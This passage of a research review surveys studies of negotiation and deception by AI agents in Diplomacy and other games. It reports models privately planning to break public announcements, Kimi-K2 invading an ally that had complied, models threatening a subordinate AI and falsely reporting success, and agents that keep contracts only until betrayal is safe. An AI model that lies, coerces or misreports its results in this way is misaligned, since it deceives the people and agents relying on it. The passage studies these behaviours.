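Human games provide a much larger sample of successful negotiation. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied about 4,000 webDiplomacy games. They used a language model to label messages for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about third parties, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. They first labelled 128 messages themselves and compared their labels with those from several models. Agreement was moderate on average.

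All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining supply centers during the year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20), and weakest for personal thoughts (0.13). These correlations are small, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers who held the same number of centers.

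The talk may not have caused the success, since players who are doing well may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them. The taxonomy also has no category for lies. A reassurance counts as a reassurance whether the sender means it or is about to attack, so the results don't show whether successful players were honest.

Li and colleagues then had three fairly small language models write replies in 1,000 situations from the human games. All three used a different mix of tactics than people did and were particularly weak at reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful phases of human games brought them closer to the human mix. The researchers did not test whether this helped the models win.

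### Is a lying rate a trait of the model?

A model's lying rate may not be a stable trait, so its record in Diplomacy may not help predict its honesty elsewhere. The best evidence for this comes from *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied three leading models in six simpler games, each played over ten rounds. In every round, a model wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. The researchers could therefore see whether a model already intended to break its word when it made the announcement.

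In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned in private to break over 90% of the announcements they broke, so these were lies even under a strict definition. The figure was at least 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in two of the games. One was El Farol, where players choose whether to visit a bar that is only worth visiting if it isn't crowded, so a false announcement can keep others away. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all of its announcements in another.

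Some models also treated an announcement as a commitment, while others treated it as non-binding. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, this difference led to gaps in the models' winnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model's results can therefore depend on whether the other players treat announcements the same way it does.

Kimi-K2 may have adapted to its opponents in a similar way. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, it played France and threatened to invade Italy, which was played by a much weaker model. Italy did everything it asked, and Kimi-K2 invaded anyway. In another game, it played Turkey, gave Constantinople to o3 in exchange for a ceasefire, and was soon eliminated. Two selected games cannot establish a pattern. The prompts also matter, because Duffy and colleagues told every model to pursue world domination and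 "expand aggressively", which gave the models little reason to keep a non-aggression pact.

Some differences between models also seem to persist across settings. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused to do a task. The results split clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported success. This fits the stories about Claude Opus 4 refusing to betray its allies, although a workplace task and a board game are very different tests. A developer's training might make a model less inclined to lie in general, while the game still determines how often it does. If so, models' honesty rankings might carry over between games better than their rates of lying, but no one has checked this by testing the same models in Diplomacy and elsewhere.

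A model that rarely lies may still be good at lying. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which one team has to bluff to survive. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model. Its success shows how well it can lie when its role requires lying, but not how readily it would lie in Diplomacy, where it could choose to keep its promises.

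## Can penalties or different scoring make honesty and cooperation pay?

If a model's honesty depends on the game it is playing, changing the game may be a better way to make it honest than changing the model. Two research teams tried this with Diplomacy. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind kept the usual goal of winning and built agents that punish broken agreements (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues changed the scoring so that all seven players can do well at once (*Welfare Diplomacy*, 2023).

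### Contracts instead of conversation

DeepMind had already trained the agents for no-press Diplomacy, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Each agent has a policy that suggests moves and a value function that estimates every player's chance of winning from a position. Kramár and colleagues left both unchanged and let the agents make deals through contracts instead of conversation. Each contract limits what two players may order on the coming turn.

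The team tested two types of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centers, or help another unit do so. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it would improve the agent's chances. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

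An exact-move contract fixes every order both players will give. Each agent can offer one contract to each of the other players, then chooses one partner from the offers it made and received. Agents compete for partners, so an offer that mostly benefits the proposer is likely to fail.

To find offers that others will accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. It selects the deal with the largest value of

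(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the players' chances of winning with the deal, d₁ and d₂ are their chances without it, and neither player may end up worse off. Suppose that each player has a 0.14 chance without a deal. A deal that gives them 0.18 each scores 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. A deal that gives them 0.20 and 0.16 scores only 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012, although the total gain is the same. The rule favours the even split.

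A player who rejects one deal might sign another, so the agents also simulate bargaining among all seven players and adjust the no-deal values to account for each player's best alternative. They compare only a sample of promising contracts, because a player may have 10²¹ or more legal combinations of orders on a turn.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than silent versions of the same agents. They won up to 2.49 times as often with contracts that specified exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate. But the game was still zero-sum, so the silent players won less often as a result. If all seven players negotiate, each still wins one game in seven on average.

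### Punishing broken contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy allow. Their more sophisticated deviator signs the same deals as an honest negotiator. It then assumes its partner will keep the contract, looks for its own best move, and breaks the contract whenever that seems better than keeping it. With an exact-move contract, it knows every order its partner will give. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

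The deviator decides whether to break a contract only after signing it, so it is unclear whether its promises count as lies. The researchers measure how truthful communication is by how many promises the agents kept.

The team tried two defences. In the milder one, an agent makes no further deals with a player who has broken a contract with it. A sanctioning agent goes further and tries to hurt the deviator for the rest of the game. It chooses moves that maximise

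own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one move gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. Before the betrayal, the agent would choose the first move. Afterwards the first scores −0.05 and the second 0.02, so it chooses the second, giving up three percentage points to cost the deviator ten.

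Refusing further deals with deviators, the agents that broke agreements, greatly reduced their advantage. Sanctioning them worked better, and when sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won much more often than deviators. When everyone keeps their word, sanctioning agents play exactly like ordinary negotiators, so the threat of sanctions doesn't hurt their results.

### A deviator that waits for the right moment

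The first deviators broke contracts for even slight gains, which made them enemies early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the risk of retaliation is low enough. It treats the risk as low if its contract partners are weak, or if the strongest partner is so dominant that this partner would probably be working against it anyway. They tested different thresholds for gain and risk against six sanctioning agents, with over 40,000 games for each combination.

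The most successful version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its exact-move contracts. On average, it first broke a peace contract on turn 82 of 101 and an exact-move contract on turn 93 of 110. It won 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with exact-move contracts. Both advantages are very small, since even the larger one means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with an equal share of 14.3% among seven players.

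The deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but this figure exaggerates the benefit of betrayal because the deviator waited for favourable positions. The share of contracts it kept can also be misleading, since an agent may sign many contracts in a game of 100 turns and one decisive betrayal hardly changes the percentage. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

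The deviator complies strategically. It keeps its promises because breaking them would usually do it more harm than good, and it stops keeping them when its partners can no longer punish it. Punishment made honesty the better strategy for most of the game, but it did not make the agent honest without the threat. It also protects weak players least, because they can do little to retaliate.

Even a population of sanctioning agents is only nearly stable. An agent still gains slightly by deviating at the right moment, so agents that kept learning might start to do it. They might also stop punishing others, because punishing hurts the punisher too. In the invented example, the sanctioning agent and the deviator together lose 13 percentage points, all of which go to the other five players, so each player would prefer someone else to do the punishing.

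In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, DeepMind's own summary, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn that these incentives could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest giving agents reputations or having them play several games against the same opponents. Either could let opponents punish a betrayal on the last turn, which they cannot do within a single game.

A larger limitation is that the agents don't use natural language. A formal contract is easy to check against a player's orders, but promises made in conversation can be vague. In the later CICERO games, about half of the broken promises that software flagged were false alarms. An agent that punished players on that evidence would often attack honest partners.

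### Changing the score

Mukobi and colleagues think standard Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation, however well its agents behave, because the game is zero-sum and no agreement can make all seven players better off. A skilled player will probably spend much of their effort deceiving and undermining others, so a program that improves at the game may be getting better at deceiving and undermining too.

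The fixed total score also does not measure how well the group cooperated. The seven players never face the common problem in which a deal would benefit everyone but they disagree about which deal to make.

Welfare Diplomacy changes the rules in three ways. Each winter, players earn welfare points equal to the number of supply centers they hold minus the units they keep. The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when someone reaches 18 centers. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no single winner.

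A player with five centers and two units, for example, earns three points that year. Disbanding both units would raise this to five but leave the centers open to attack. If everyone cooperated, six players could take five centers each and the seventh could take four, all in the first year. They could then disband every unit and earn the maximum each year until the end.

The researchers considered a simpler way to make the game general-sum: rewarding players for their centers but making each additional center worth less. They rejected it because players could take the unclaimed centers and then leave their units where they were. Welfare points give players a reason to disarm, which requires more trust.

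### Why disarmament needs a threat

Mukobi and colleagues proved that mutual disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game. Each player starts with one unit in a home center, next to an unclaimed center. The unclaimed centers all border one another, so any player can reach any other. Under the plan, each player takes their nearest unclaimed center on the first turn, waits until an agreed year, and then disbands all their units. If anyone deviates, the others take that player's centers.

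With at least six players, this plan to disarm is a Nash equilibrium for almost any agreed year, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it alone. The exception is disarming two years before the final year, because a player could then rebuild and seize undefended centers too late for the others to retaliate. The earlier the players disarm, the better for everyone.

The earlier the players disarm, the more they need a credible threat of retaliation. If they all keep their units until the last winter, the only tempting way to break the agreement is to disarm early, and the others can then occupy the empty centers. If everyone disarms in the first year, a player has years to rebuild and attack, so the agreement will hold only if the others can rearm and respond together.

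A variant of the simplified game also creates a bargaining problem. Two players are next to the same unclaimed center, and a stable agreement could give it to either of them, but each wants it for themselves. Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes on the real map, especially in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can all compete for centers. They have not proved that the full game has the same stable agreements.

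### How language models played in 2023

The researchers tested six language models of the time, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Copies of one model played all seven powers for ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Each model played only five games, because most games used more than three million tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

The main measure was Nash welfare, the product of the seven players' average points per year. Like the Nash bargaining solution, it favors an even spread of points, and it falls to zero if any player earns nothing. GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 did better than a program that moved at random, but many of the others did not.

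GPT-4's games were very peaceful. Its players took unclaimed centers, soon began to disband their units and did not rearm. They also bargained very little. In one game, Austria planned to take Bulgaria but dropped the plan as soon as Turkey said it wanted Bulgaria too.

GPT-4 players captured far fewer centers from each other in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. In one standard game, Austria told Russia it was moving its army out of Galicia to demilitarize the province, but ordered another army in. The researchers did not see such scheming in the welfare games they read. The new scoring seems to have changed the model's behaviour, but its instructions also stated the new goal, so the results do not show that a model trained on Welfare Diplomacy would become more cooperative elsewhere.

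### One exploiter was enough

Mukobi and colleagues tested whether this peace could survive an aggressive player by building an exploiter from two programs. It first played as GPT-4 and disarmed with the others. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it switched to a no-press program that DeepMind had trained to conquer territory in the standard game. When it held more than ten centers, or with two years left, it switched back to GPT-4, disbanded its units and collected welfare points. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

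A single exploiter could profit. Two exploiters together took more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers ran only one game for each of five possible lone exploiters. They reported the best result, which probably overstates the typical gain.

In the transcripts, the models rarely organised a joint defence, even when they recognised the danger. In one game, Germany was the exploiter and had captured an English home center. England, which had no units left, praised Germany for keeping its non-aggression pacts. Austria noted that Germany's aggression was worrying, then disbanded its last unit. In another game, Russia captured all of Turkey's centers, and Turkey still described its disarmament as a success.

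Human players might have been less trusting. Mukobi and colleagues asked Diplomacy players online how they thought people would play Welfare Diplomacy. The respondents, none of whom had played it, expected more stable alliances and some disarmament, but also betrayals near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it. The game also still lacked a base of skilled human players whose games could train or test an AI.

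### Later runs with newer models

Later studies have used Welfare Diplomacy for other purposes. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes it among six strategy games for testing models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5. Its main scores combine results from several games, so they do not show how well each model cooperated in Diplomacy. In one sample game, Russia attacks, and the model playing Germany abandons its plan for complete disarmament. It proposes rebuilding its forces and coordinating with Austria, England and France to retake Budapest. GPT-4 usually failed to respond this way, but one example doesn't show that newer models do so reliably.

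*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used Diplomacy to study translation errors. Copies of gemma-4-31B, a fairly small Google model, played games lasting four in-game years. When all seven players communicated in English, welfare was high and conflicts were rare. Welfare was lower when they could not communicate or sent random messages, so the content of their messages mattered.

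In other games, players used different languages and communicated through translation software. The software sometimes translated "disarmament" as "armament", and games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts. The correlation was modest (0.34) and does not prove that the errors caused the conflicts.

Neither study included an exploiter, and no one appears to have published a repeat of that test with newer models. Cost is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 and $250 to benchmark each model on the standard game in 2025.

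### Both approaches depend on punishment

Welfare Diplomacy gives players more to gain from cooperation, but it doesn't remove the need to punish defectors. Disarmed neighbours are easy to attack, so a peaceful agreement can make betrayal more tempting. Kramár and colleagues built punishment into their agents, while Mukobi and colleagues left it to the language models, which mostly failed to punish anyone.

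Punishing another player puts the punisher at a disadvantage in both games. In standard Diplomacy, the punisher gives up some of its own chance of winning, while a player who rearms in Welfare Diplomacy loses a point per year for each new unit. Punishment in the standard game can help honest players avoid losing to deviators, but it cannot raise the average result. In Welfare Diplomacy, it could protect an agreement that makes everyone better off.

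An obvious next experiment would be to give DeepMind's sanctioning rule to language models playing Welfare Diplomacy and see whether an exploiter still gains. Even if the rule worked, the result might not apply outside the game. Mukobi and colleagues say it is unclear how well findings from Diplomacy transfer to the real world, where it can be much harder to identify and punish whoever breaks an agreement.
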